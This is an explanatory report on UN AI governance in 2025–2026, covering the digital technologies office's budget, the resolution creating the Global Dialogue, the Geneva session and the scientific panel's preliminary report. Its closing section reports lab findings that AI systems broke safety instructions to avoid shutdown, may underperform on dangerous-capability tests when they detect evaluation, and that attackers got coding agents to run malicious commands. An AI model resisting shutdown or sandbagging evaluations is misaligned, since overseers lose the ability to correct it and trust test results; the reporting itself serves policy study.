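In March 2025 Guterres also launched UN80, a reform meant to cut costs and simplify the organisation. It has three parts: efficiency savings, a review of the tasks that governments have given the UN, and possible changes to its structure. The savings affected the Office in September, when Guterres revised the 2026 budget before governments had voted on it. He withdrew the Office's one administrative support post and lowered the grade of another post. He also cut all the money for consultants and reduced travel from $133,100 to $38,100. The Office would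 hold fewer substantive meetings, and more of them online.

This reduced the Office's first request for 2026 by 15.1 per cent, but the revised request was only 0.7 per cent below the Office's 2025 funding and still included two more posts than before. For the Secretariat as a whole, Guterres proposed 15.1 per cent less money and 18.8 per cent fewer posts than in 2025. UN80 therefore removed most of the Office's planned growth, but the Office avoided the kind of cut that larger departments faced. The Assembly adopted the UN's 2026 budget without a vote on 30 December 2025, IISD reported.

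The travel cut may matter more than its size suggests, since much of the Office's work is bringing people together. Online meetings are cheaper and help participants who cannot afford a trip to New York or Geneva, but they are a poor substitute for the private conversations in which diplomats often settle disagreements.

### Sharing the field with other agencies

At least a dozen UN and related bodies were already working on digital cooperation when governments created the Office. ITU handles telecommunications and technical standards, UNESCO has a recommendation on AI ethics, and the UN human rights office examines how technology affects people's rights. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) helps governments with digital projects. The World Health Organization, the International Labour Organization and the World Trade Organization cover AI where it affects health, work and trade.

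Several coordination groups also existed. The most relevant are:

- **The Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence**, set up in 2020. ITU and UNESCO run it, with voluntary funding, to bring the UN's technical and ethical work on AI together.
- **The UN Group on the Information Society**, set up in 2006 to follow up the World Summit. It had 39 member agencies in 2024, with ITU as its secretariat.
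- **The working group on digital technologies**, which the Office and ITU chair. Its vice-chairs include the human rights office, UNESCO, UNDP and the UN's trade and development body.

ITU has a leading position in all three groups and a much longer history in the field, while the Office has a leading position in only one group. The Office's advantages are its closeness to the Secretary-General and a remit that is not limited to one subject. The Secretary-General's representatives argued in 2024 that no existing body had a mandate broad enough to coordinate work on the whole Compact.

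The Office's work overlaps with that of other UN bodies. A government that wants help with an AI strategy could reasonably approach the Office, ITU, UNESCO or UNDP. A dispute about facial recognition could involve the human rights office on privacy, UNESCO on ethics and ITU on technical standards. Shared working groups can stop these bodies from giving contradictory advice, but the Office cannot settle disagreements between them.

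ACABQ made the clearest official complaint when it called for the UN to map its coordination arrangements in full and identify the gaps, to avoid "duplication and overlap". In a 2023 policy paper on the proposed Compact, Guterres had also pointed to overlapping efforts. He proposed more regular cooperation between the existing bodies and a small office to organise it. Critics of the Compact feared that a new centre in New York would weaken forums that already worked.

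A more charitable view of the overlap is that the agencies should keep their own programmes, because they have expertise that a team of six or eight people could never build up, and the Office should make sure they know about each other's work. It is difficult to tell from outside whether the Office succeeds. On 21 September 2026, for instance, it held its Digital Cooperation Day in New York, and ITU and UNDP opened their own digital event at UN headquarters that evening. *Digital@UNGA 2026* (Roberts, Zakhozhyi and Lao, 2026) describes the evening event as the fourth of its kind, so the series predates the Office. Holding both events on one day could reflect sensible planning for visitors who had already travelled to New York, or institutions keeping their own platforms.

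The Office's location has also caused some disagreement. It keeps staff in Geneva because many agencies that work on technology are there. During the 2024 consultations, some delegations also asked for a presence in the global South, and ACABQ wanted the Office to have staff in the UN's regional commissions. The Office now lists its locations as New York, Geneva and Valencia, all in rich countries.

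### Capacity-building and the proposed Global Fund for AI

Many governments care less about the risks of frontier AI than about whether they will have the skills, data and computing power to use AI at all. The Office's plans for 2025 to 2027 included work with the UN's Technology Bank, which supports the least developed countries. The two bodies would look for technologies these countries could adopt, study what had worked elsewhere, and use AI to speed up scientific research.

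Of the two larger projects, the AI capacity-building network that Schoemaker described has moved faster. Centres have been nominated for it, but nomination is an early step, and the number of centres does not show how much training or computing power they provide.

The Global Fund for AI was still a proposal in September 2026. Governments pledged no money for it in the Compact, and the $3 billion sought is about 570 times what the Envoy's office raised from donors in almost four years. Donors might give more readily to a fund for projects in developing countries than to an office in New York, but nothing in the UN's fundraising for digital cooperation so far suggests that it could raise billions without support from several large governments or technology companies.

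How much money is needed depends on what countries want to do with it. In its November 2026 brief, the Panel concluded that useful AI capacity does not require building frontier models, citing documented benefits from systems designed for particular tasks in health and agriculture. It also found that AI systems perform much worse in many underrepresented languages, and that users can bypass safety protections more easily in some of them.

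The brief suggests that countries work with native speakers to build test sets in their own languages. A government could then check whether a model is accurate and safe for its population before a hospital or ministry buys it. The test sets would cost far less than a large computing centre, so the network could do useful work before the fund exists. This work would help less in countries that want their own computing infrastructure or cannot afford to keep trained specialists.

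### Amandeep Singh Gill and the next Secretary-General

Amandeep Singh Gill, a former Indian diplomat, leads the Office. He became the Envoy on Technology in 2022 and stayed on when the Office replaced the Envoy's team. His title is now Under-Secretary-General and Special Envoy for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Under-Secretaries-General are among the UN's most senior officials, and the rank helps him get meetings with ministers and company executives that a team this size might not otherwise get.

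Guterres is stepping down after ten years, and a new Secretary-General takes office on 1 January 2027. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026), by writers from the advocacy and research group Center for AI and Digital Policy, calls the choice of successor critical for AI governance. Guterres pushed for the Envoy, the Advisory Body and the Compact, so the Office is losing its most important supporter inside the UN.

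The next Secretary-General can choose someone else to lead the Office. Closing the Office would be much harder than dropping a donor-funded envoy, because the Office is based on a General Assembly decision and has posts in the regular budget.

Guterres also wanted the rank of Under-Secretary-General for a Special Envoy for Future Generations, another product of the Pact for the Future, but ACABQ did not agree to the senior post. In September 2025 he withdrew his request for the envoy's office, which would have had five posts and cost $1.06 million in 2026.

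The Office has passed that stage, but its present form is not guaranteed. ACABQ, which recommended starting small, also asked for a later reassessment of the Office's structure and needs. The parts of UN80 that deal with tasks and structure could also lead to mergers between UN bodies that do similar work. Guterres said in 2025 that any such changes would appear in future budgets, which his successor will have to prepare and defend to member states.

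## The Global Dialogue on AI Governance and its first session

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and will meet next in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The main document from Geneva is an 18-page summary that the two chairs issued in their own name. The chairs of the New York session have the harder task of looking for points on AI governance that governments can agree on.

### How governments negotiated resolution 79/325

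The Compact committed governments to start the Dialogue but left most of the details open. In November 2024 Philémon Yang, then President of the General Assembly, asked the ambassadors of Spain and Costa Rica to lead negotiations on them, according to the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *Spain and Costa Rica will act as co-facilitators in consultations* (2025). The ambassadors, Héctor Gómez Hernández of Spain and Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica, first met governments on 17 January 2025. They consulted outside groups on 18 February, met governments again the next day, and then set out the main points in the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025).

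Their first full draft, of 19 March, had a faster timetable than the final text. CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* describes a first Dialogue in New York in September 2025 and a second in Geneva in 2026, each with a segment for heads of state and government. Governments later turned the September 2025 meeting into an informal launch and moved the first full session to July 2026. The draft also listed the Office, ITU and UNESCO as bodies that could provide a secretariat. In the final resolution, governments ask the Secretary-General to arrange support "within existing resources and mandates" and name only the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI for this role.

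In a letter of 4 June, the co-facilitators told governments that their second revision contained "bridging proposals" on points where delegations disagreed (United Nations, 2025). That draft described the needs of developing countries only as "capacity gaps". The third revision, of 24 June, expanded this to include access to AI applications, high-performance computing and related skills. It also added a theme on open-source software, open data and open AI models. Both additions remained in the final text.

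The co-facilitators had more trouble with the question of what the meetings should lead to. The relevant paragraph changed in each of these versions:

| Version | What would follow the first two Dialogues |
|---|---|
| UN General Assembly draft of 4 June 2025 | A chapter on AI governance in the review of the Compact |
| UN General Assembly draft of 24 June | A separate General Assembly resolution on AI governance, before the review |
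| UN General Assembly draft of 17 July | A declaration that governments would negotiate and that other stakeholders could endorse |
| Adopted text, 26 August | "Common understandings" that the 2027 co-chairs seek in consultations with governments |

None of these outcomes would have been legally binding on states, but a resolution or a declaration would have required governments to negotiate a full text on AI governance, line by line, by a fixed date. The idea of a resolution was contentious, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025).

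The co-facilitators tried to close the talks with the declaration still in the text. On 17 July Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) put the fourth revision under a silence procedure that ended at 1 p.m. the next day. The text changed again after that deadline, so at least some governments must have been unwilling to accept it. The published drafts do not identify them. The final version replaced "negotiations" with "consultations", dropped the declaration and removed the chance for other stakeholders to endorse the result, though the co-chairs must take those stakeholders' contributions into account.

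Governments also tightened the limit on military subjects. The June draft excluded military AI only from the resolution itself, but the final text excludes it from everything the Panel and the Dialogue do.

The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. The UN press release on the meeting, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, reports no state dissociating itself from the text. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, came closest to a reservation, warning other delegations not to mistake the group's "considerable flexibility" for a compromise on its core priorities, above all capacity-building and a real part in AI processes. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, welcomed the consensus.

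The United States let the AI resolution pass, though on the same day it asked for a vote on a separate text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and was the only state to vote against it. A month later, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told a UN debate that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", Axios (2025) reported. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* places the American opposition in a Security Council debate on 24 September, the day before the UN launched the Dialogue. The resolution gives no body control over AI, so Kratsios was objecting to what the process might become.

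### What the Dialogue may do

Under the final text of the UN General Assembly resolution, the Dialogue is a platform to discuss international cooperation and to share best practices and lessons learned. Its stated aim is to help AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals and to close digital divides. Safety is one of seven themes. For the Geneva session, the organisers grouped the seven into four clusters, which the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the meeting's website, matches to the resolution:

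| Cluster in Geneva | Themes in the resolution |
|---|---|
| AI opportunities and implications | Social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications |
| Bridging AI divides | Capacity gaps; open-source software, open data and open AI models |
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Development of such systems; interoperability of governance approaches |
| Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights | Human rights in the field of AI; transparency, accountability and human oversight |

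Each Dialogue lasts up to two days and takes place alongside an existing UN event. The location alternates between Geneva and New York. The programme must include a plenary meeting open to all stakeholders, a high-level segment for governments, a presentation of the Panel's annual report, and thematic discussions. The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each Dialogue, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, and the co-chairs choose the main topics.

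The Dialogue has few rules on who may speak. It involves "Governments and all relevant stakeholders", but the resolution does not define a relevant stakeholder or reserve speaking time for anyone outside government, so the co-chairs and their secretariat decide much of this in practice. The resolution also encourages donors to fund travel for participants from developing countries, and requires those donors to make their contributions public.

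The resolution calls for the Dialogue to meet yearly and sets no end date, but it does not guarantee a third meeting. Governments named host events only for 2026 and 2027, and may decide on the future of the arrangements when they review the Compact. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that some participants in a July 2026 discussion took this to mean that the Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more, which is more definite than the resolution's text.

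The process can produce two kinds of document with very different standing. One is the summary that the co-chairs write of every Dialogue. Governments do not negotiate or adopt it, so delegations have no need to block sentences they dislike, and none can claim that the others have agreed to what it says.

The co-chairs of the second Dialogue must hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. The governments themselves have to agree, and the result will feed into the review of the Compact and "further discussions". The resolution does not specify how long the text should be, whether governments must adopt it formally, or what happens if they fail to agree. Governments could also agree on which areas are priorities without agreeing on what to do about them.

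### Six months of consultations

Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, both ambassadors to the UN in New York, chaired the first Dialogue. ITU and UNESCO coordinated the chairs' joint secretariat, which worked with the Office. At a press briefing before the session, López described the Dialogue as a universal forum that should produce tangible outcomes, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*.

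The thematic and regional consultations began in January 2026, IT-Online reported. They drew more than 1,500 written submissions. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that over half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society groups sent more than any other type of participant.

Tanner and colleagues point out that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first, and transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly. The ranking does not measure world opinion, because the people and organisations included chose to respond. But many of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, which suggests that safety is not a concern of rich countries alone. The difference between governments and the other groups matters because only governments take part in agreeing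 the common understandings.

### Two days in Geneva

The first morning was for the opening ceremony, the Panel's preliminary report and statements by senior officials and other participants. The timetable in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* shows the discussions on opportunities and on AI divides running at the same time that afternoon, so a one-person delegation could attend only one. Discussions on safety and human rights followed the next morning. The last afternoon had more government statements and a session called "Dialogue of Dialogues", in which speakers compared the UN process with other initiatives.

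Guterres made the most specific proposals. In his opening speech, transcribed in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, he called for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks. He also proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge for companies, with three rules:

- no company should offer an AI system that children can use without child-specific safety testing and independent oversight
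- companies must prevent their AI from producing sexual images of children, and must find, report and take down any that appear
- when a child shows signs of distress, the system must stop and connect the child to human support.

The pledge is closer to an operational commitment than any of the Compact's requests to AI companies. But in his speech Guterres set no deadline for the pledge, named no company that had accepted it, and did not say who would provide the independent oversight. He also asked AI companies to publish their systems' carbon, water and land footprints and to run all data centres on renewable energy by 2030. These were all appeals by the Secretary-General, and the Dialogue has no procedure for adopting them.

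Although Guterres noted that the Dialogue was about civilian AI, he also called for a legal ban on weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. He pointed out that the same models and chips were already in use on battlefields.

At the safety discussion the next day, co-chair Rebecca Finlay took up his call for common baselines and ways to verify them, according to a United Nations transcript. In his closing speech (*Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, United Nations), Tammsaar said the safety discussion had dealt with "a shared minimum baseline and common technical standards". He did not say what the baseline would contain or that governments had accepted one.

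Many government speakers focused on access to AI. In the discussion on AI divides, China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, said that the UN should be the main channel for AI governance and that countries should be free to choose AI products without pressure to take sides, according to 新华网's *中方代表在联合国人工智能治理全球对话首次会议上发言* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. Russia's deputy minister for digital development complained that the companies and countries that control models, cloud services and chips sometimes restrict access to them, and offered to share Russian experience in building language models. Both countries are rivals of the United States, but a poorer country with no stake in that rivalry could also worry about depending on foreign suppliers.

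The European Union's representative, Roberto Viola, asked for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. Katie Strickland, an adviser in the White House's science and technology office, stressed AI adoption, economic growth and uses that preserve liberty. Romania welcomed the bilateral talks between leading AI powers and hoped they would deepen, in effect acknowledging that some of the most important discussions take place outside the Dialogue.

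At the session, ITU, UNESCO and the UN Development Programme presented an expanded UN AI Resource Hub, an online directory of more than 1,000 AI projects across the UN system. It has a new page where governments can look for training, fellowships and technical help. UNESCO's speaker counted 623 capacity-building initiatives, of which only 87 (14 per cent) involved more than one UN body. This supports the complaint that UN agencies often work on the same problems separately.

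### Who attended

Published attendance figures differ widely, partly because some count registrations:

- The UN's website gives delegations from 163 countries.
- CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* has the same number of countries, with more than 3,000 participants, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations from outside government.
- Tammsaar announced more than 4,200 registered participants from nearly 170 member states at the close of the meeting.
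- EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the European Union's diplomatic service, gives more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants.
- A day after the session, Tammsaar spoke of over 100 countries and 2,200 participants, according to Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance*.

CADE's numbers, given with its account of the co-chairs' summary, are probably the most reliable for actual attendance, and 4,200 is more likely the number who registered. The low figure of 2,200 remains unexplained. On the UN's count of 163, about 30 of its 193 member states sent no delegation, so claims that all member states took part are accurate only as a description of who could attend.

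The United States sent only an assistant-secretary-level official from the Commerce Department, and no senior American was on the UN's list of featured guests, according to *国际会议时间变了，“过去迁就美国，现在方便中国”* (留白, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site Guancha that relays Christian Science Monitor reporting. Senior officials from France, Japan and India spoke. The article contrasts the American presence with a high-level Chinese one, but it covers a whole week of AI meetings in Geneva, not just the Dialogue. In the Dialogue's session on AI divides, China's speaker was its resident ambassador.

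Given Strickland's remarks, Aneja and Gupta go too far in describing the United States as absent. But their point holds, because American policy shapes both the AI industry and the choices of allied governments. A junior delegation can report back to Washington but is unlikely to have authority to make new commitments. 留白 also mentions an ITU working group on standards for trustworthy AI agents, announced the same week, whose creation the US government had approved but which it had not joined. This suggests that American officials were more willing to tolerate narrow technical work than a political process on governance.

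### The co-chairs' summary

López and Tammsaar released their summary on 8 September 2026, according to Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from a research centre at New York University. The entry for it in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out four areas of "emerging convergence":

1. AI holds great promise for development and innovation, provided that people weigh its opportunities against its risks and that countries build capacity as well as gaining access.
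2. Gaps in infrastructure, connectivity, computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
3. Developers and governments must consider human rights throughout the life of an AI system, and in particular must protect children from harm.
4. Governing AI takes cooperation between governments, companies and institutions, and the UN is unusually well placed to bring them together because every country belongs to it.

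None of the four deals specifically with the safety of frontier AI. The first treats risk as something to weigh against opportunity, and the third covers harm to children, a narrower safety problem. The common baselines that Guterres requested and the safety session discussed are not among the four. The omission is notable because most groups outside government had ranked safety first. The co-chairs may have found too little agreement among delegations to claim convergence, even in a document that needed nobody's approval.

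The first and fourth areas are also easy to accept, because a government could agree that opportunities and risks both matter, or that international cooperation is needed, without changing anything. The second is more practical because it points to investment, although no one is assigned the cost.

The summary also records that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", according to the passage quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The disagreement over priorities is central to the task of the 2027 co-chairs, who have to find common understandings on priority areas.

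### Which delegations mentioned human rights

The third area of convergence looks less secure when compared with delegations' written statements from the session, which the legal scholars Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns examined in *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

| Statement | Human rights |
|---|---|
| Group of 77 and China | No mention, nor of dignity or freedom |
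| Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building | No mention |
| Türkiye | No mention |
| Japan | No mention |
| European Union | Human-centric AI grounded in international human rights law |
| Australia | Human-centric AI grounded in international human rights law |
| Uruguay | Human-centric AI grounded in international human rights law |

The scholars conclude that governments disagree on whether a global approach based on human rights is needed. That is a fair reading of the statements, but leaving human rights out of a short speech is weak evidence of opposition to such an approach. Japan belonged to the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention, which is largely about human rights. Uruguay is a member of the Group of 77, so a country can support human rights language that its bloc's joint statement omits. The Group of 77 represents well over 100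 countries, and its statements tend to contain what all of them can accept.

The omission from the group's statement still matters for 2027. Governments already accepted human rights language on AI in the Compact and in resolution 78/265, so they could probably repeat it. A new understanding, for example on limits to biometric surveillance, would need active support from many countries whose joint statement prioritized other issues.

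EJIL: Talk! sees little prospect of agreement on basic governance principles either. Speakers often asked for coordination between regulators but said very little about which forum should prevent AI from becoming a threat to peace or security. EJIL: Talk! identifies one recurring theme that could lead to commitments: universal access to AI technology, with governments able to set conditions on that access. This theme fits the UN's work on development and gives developing countries a reason to discuss oversight, because a government that acquires an AI system needs to know how to test and control it.

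### Criticism and the organisers' reply

Civil society groups objected to how the organisers ran the process and what it covered. On 8 July the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of companies, rights groups and academics, brought participants together in Geneva to discuss the session. Several organisations said they had no chance to engage, and described some consultations as "more monologue than dialogue". They wanted to know how the organisers chose contributors and used the written submissions. Participants welcomed human rights as one of the four clusters but found the discussion weaker on the subject than they had hoped.

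A group of coalitions made more detailed requests in a joint report, which CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* summarises. They asked for visa help for participants from developing countries, confirmation of speakers at least two weeks ahead, and a way for people without a speaking slot to contribute. They also wanted the co-chairs' summary to include red lines, meaning uses of AI that governments should prohibit. Their list covered biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, AI that uses lethal force, and AI that makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats worse.

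The four areas of convergence include no such prohibition. The co-chairs had reasons for caution, since lethal force falls largely outside the Dialogue's non-military remit and listing bans that governments had not agreed to would have misrepresented the meeting. However, they could have recorded the requests as civil society proposals.

Aneja and Gupta, of the research group Digital Futures Lab, argue that the problem goes beyond procedure. They object to the assumption that more access to AI is always good, and note that the programme placed opportunities and capacity ahead of safety and human rights. They also think the discussions seldom examined the responsibility of frontier AI companies and of governments that deploy harmful systems. In their view, researchers and affected communities have already documented many of these harms, so the world needs action more than another forum. They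 want mandatory disclosures and enforceable red lines.

The Dialogue cannot provide enforcement under its present rules. Some other suggestions are more realistic, such as giving regulators and civil society groups practical tools for procurement, gathering evidence and reporting incidents. A government could use these tools at home without waiting for a global agreement, and sharing them would fall within the Dialogue's mandate to exchange best practices.

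The co-chairs answered some of the criticism in person at the 8 July event. Tammsaar acknowledged the complaint that the meeting had not accommodated every member state, and pointed to efforts to pay for those who could not afford to travel. López admitted that Indigenous peoples, environmental groups and women's groups had been missing, partly because of language barriers. She thought the regional consultations had worked especially well for this reason, and urged participants to organise early so that those groups could attend in 2027. The report of the event does not record an answer on how the organisers had used the submissions. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), published three weeks after the event, still listed greater transparency on that point among participants' priorities.

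Some participants in the discussion reported by Tanner and colleagues were more positive, and saw Geneva as the first real opportunity for governments of the global South to shape AI governance. Others found the exchanges abstract. In *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, an intergovernmental research body for developing countries, asked the meeting for financing and measurable progress. Tammsaar seemed to accept much of this. In his closing speech he said the gap was in "practical mechanisms" rather than principles, and relayed a challenge to arrive in New York with "named, supported, and result-oriented commitments".

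### Preparing for New York

On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of the Republic of Korea as co-chairs of the second Dialogue. The UN's updated *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page lists the dates as 3 and 4 May 2027, back-to-back with a UN forum on science, technology and innovation. As with the first pair of co-chairs, one comes from a very small state. Korea has experience negotiating on AI safety from hosting the 2024 summit in Seoul.

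The co-chairs have 199 days between their appointment and the meeting. Tammsaar's staff spent 249 days preparing for Geneva and did not have to seek an agreement among governments. A new Secretary-General will also take office during the co-chairs' preparations. The resolution requires the common understandings as an input to the review of the Compact in September 2027, not as a product of the Dialogue itself, so the co-chairs may have some time after May to finish them. But governments would then be discussing the text during the final preparations for the review.

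The Center on International Cooperation recommends that the co-chairs use the Panel's work to guide the consultations and the choice of themes. This could help where governments disagree about evidence, such as whether a safeguard works. It would help less with disputes over who should pay for computing power or whether the UN is the right forum, because those are political choices.

Child protection looks like the most promising subject. It is part of the third area of convergence, and Guterres has proposed rules that companies could follow. In June 2026, the G7 leaders also called for AI systems that are safe by design and suited to the user's age. The United States belongs to the G7, so on this subject at least, it has already accepted similar language elsewhere. Governments could agree, for instance, that companies should test a chatbot for risks to children before letting children use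 it, and then discuss who should check the results.

A common baseline for frontier AI would be much harder. Governments would have to decide which models it covers and what developers must show, and the United States would have to accept a UN text after rejecting global governance of AI. Williams and Cha could meet the wording of their mandate by agreeing on a list of priority areas that includes safety, without attempting a baseline. That would fall well short of the commitments Tammsaar asked for, but governments have never negotiated a text of this kind through the Dialogue, and the resolution gives the co-chairs no way to press them to go further.

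## The UN's scientific panel on AI

The Panel's job is to give governments a shared account of the evidence before they meet in the Dialogue. Its 40 members assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and publish an annual report and shorter thematic briefs. By December 2026 they had published a preliminary report and two briefs.

### How the UN chose the members

The UN ran an open call for panel candidates from 25 September to 31 October 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. In its *Open Call for Candidates*, the UN asked for outstanding expertise in AI or a related field and an interdisciplinary perspective, and excluded employees of the UN system. Governments could nominate candidates, and the selectors had to give those nominations "due consideration".

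After ITU, UNESCO and the Office completed their review, which the UN described as independent, Guterres sent his 40 nominees to the General Assembly. The Assembly appointed them for a term from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029.

No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. The Panel has 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries, eight of them African. China, Germany and the United States have two members each. Tech Policy Press' *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue* warned that the two-member limit could exclude world-class researchers. This is a real drawback, since American and Chinese institutions produced 94 of the 107 notable AI models of 2025, according to the Panel's own report. But the members also have to judge research on health, children's rights and languages, where experience building large models matters less.

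The limit on nationality does little to restrict the influence of American companies. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke counts four members whose main job is at a large American technology firm. Only two members are American, so at least two of these four are from other countries. Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

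### Rules and staff

Under the UN General Assembly resolution, the members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country. At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, they chose Yoshua Bengio of Canada, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Maria Ressa of the Philippines, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The Panel can set up working groups, consult outside experts informally and brief the Assembly up to twice a year.

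The panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". For example, members can report that a safeguard often fails in tests, but should not tell governments which law to pass.

Members serve in a personal capacity. They promise not to take instructions from any government or other source, and must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict.

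The Office coordinates the Panel's secretariat, which Gill heads. Oweke writes that governments had been unwilling to give the Office this role and preferred to draw on several UN agencies, which is why the resolution names the Inter-Agency Working Group. The secretariat includes staff from ITU, UNESCO and other UN bodies. Three editors from the United Nations University help with drafting and answer to the Panel on content. According to the Panel's *FAQ*, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve the findings.

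### The appointment vote

The United States asked for a recorded vote on the list of members. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The other 72 member states did not record a vote.

The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than "regulate or stifle" a technology that will shape economic and strategic competition. Inquirer, a Philippine news outlet, reported that the United States also feared authoritarian governments could influence such bodies, and objected to the "nontransparent way" the UN had selected the Panel's members.

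Ukraine supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about the member Russia had nominated. Its delegate said this person had close links with Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, and might therefore have a conflict of interest. The Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so Ukraine could not vote against that one alone. Neither Paraguay nor Tunisia gave a reason in the UN's account of the meeting.

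At the meeting, China asked the Panel to make capacity-building a "core issue". The United Kingdom urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures.

### A report written in three months

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before the Dialogue opened in Geneva. Members had about three months to write it, and in that time they met in person for three days and online more than 60 times. The UN had announced the Panel's first annual report for this date, but in its press release the Panel (2026) instead promised a first comprehensive report in 2027.

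Parts of the report show signs of haste. The executive summary states that over 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but the chapter on the economy gives 1940 as the baseline and limits the figure to the United States. The report also repeats that 118 countries take no part in major AI governance discussions, citing the UN's trade and development body. The number matches the Advisory Body's 2024 count, which covered only seven initiatives.

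The report has seven domains. The table gives one finding from each.

| Domain | Example of a finding |
|---|---|
| AI science, advances and trajectories | The top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for AI, rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | AI helped screen over 600,000 people in India for a diabetic eye disease, with an existing care network providing follow-up |
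| Economy | Forecasts range from under 1 per cent more productivity over ten years to a tenfold rise in output under full automation |
| Security, systems and environment | Attackers got widely used AI coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84 per cent of attempts |
| Human rights, information and democracy | Additional training made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and their false claims persuaded people as well as true ones |
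| Culture, autonomy and child safety | An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes |
| Management, governance and reliability | More than 40 types of governance instrument exist, but they rarely measure whether they work |

Newer models have already far exceeded the 45 per cent score, so the report is more useful for its trends than for its record scores. One trend is that AI agents, systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision, can finish increasingly long software tasks on their own. The Panel cites a study in which the length of these tasks doubled every four to seven months.

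Another major theme is the concentration of AI in a few countries and companies. The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15 per cent. Private companies produced 91 per cent of the notable models of 2025. Over a billion people use conversational AI every week, but most of their governments cannot inspect the systems or fully adapt them to local needs. A country can therefore have access to AI and still depend on foreign companies for its safeguards.

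The Panel concludes most consistently that the benefits of AI depend on how people design and introduce the systems. In a trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, a standard chatbot improved performance in mathematics practice by 48 per cent, and a version that gave guided hints improved it by 127 per cent. In a later test, students who had used the standard chatbot did worse than expected from their practice. The guided version reduced this problem.

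### Safeguards and loss of control

The Panel found "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. These experiments show that the behaviour is possible, but not how often it would happen in ordinary use. The Panel also found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems do not yet exist.

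A related weakness of testing is that a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness. For instance, it could perform worse on a test for dangerous abilities, whether or not someone has instructed it to. Evaluators could then learn little from a good test result about how the model behaves after release.

Outsiders also depend on the companies for information. Developers largely design the safety tests for their own models and set the thresholds at which they restrict a release. Apart from some legally required disclosures, government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. The Panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which undergo standardised independent assessment. It describes several partial remedies, including tests in realistic working environments, deeper access for trusted evaluators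 and systems for reporting incidents.

The report's clearest example of an ability with both good and bad uses comes from computer security. On a standard set of tasks, the best AI agents of 2026 could reproduce known software flaws 83 per cent of the time, up from 23 per cent a year earlier. Mozilla used advanced models to find weaknesses in its Firefox browser and fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Criminals could use the same ability to find flaws before anyone repairs them.

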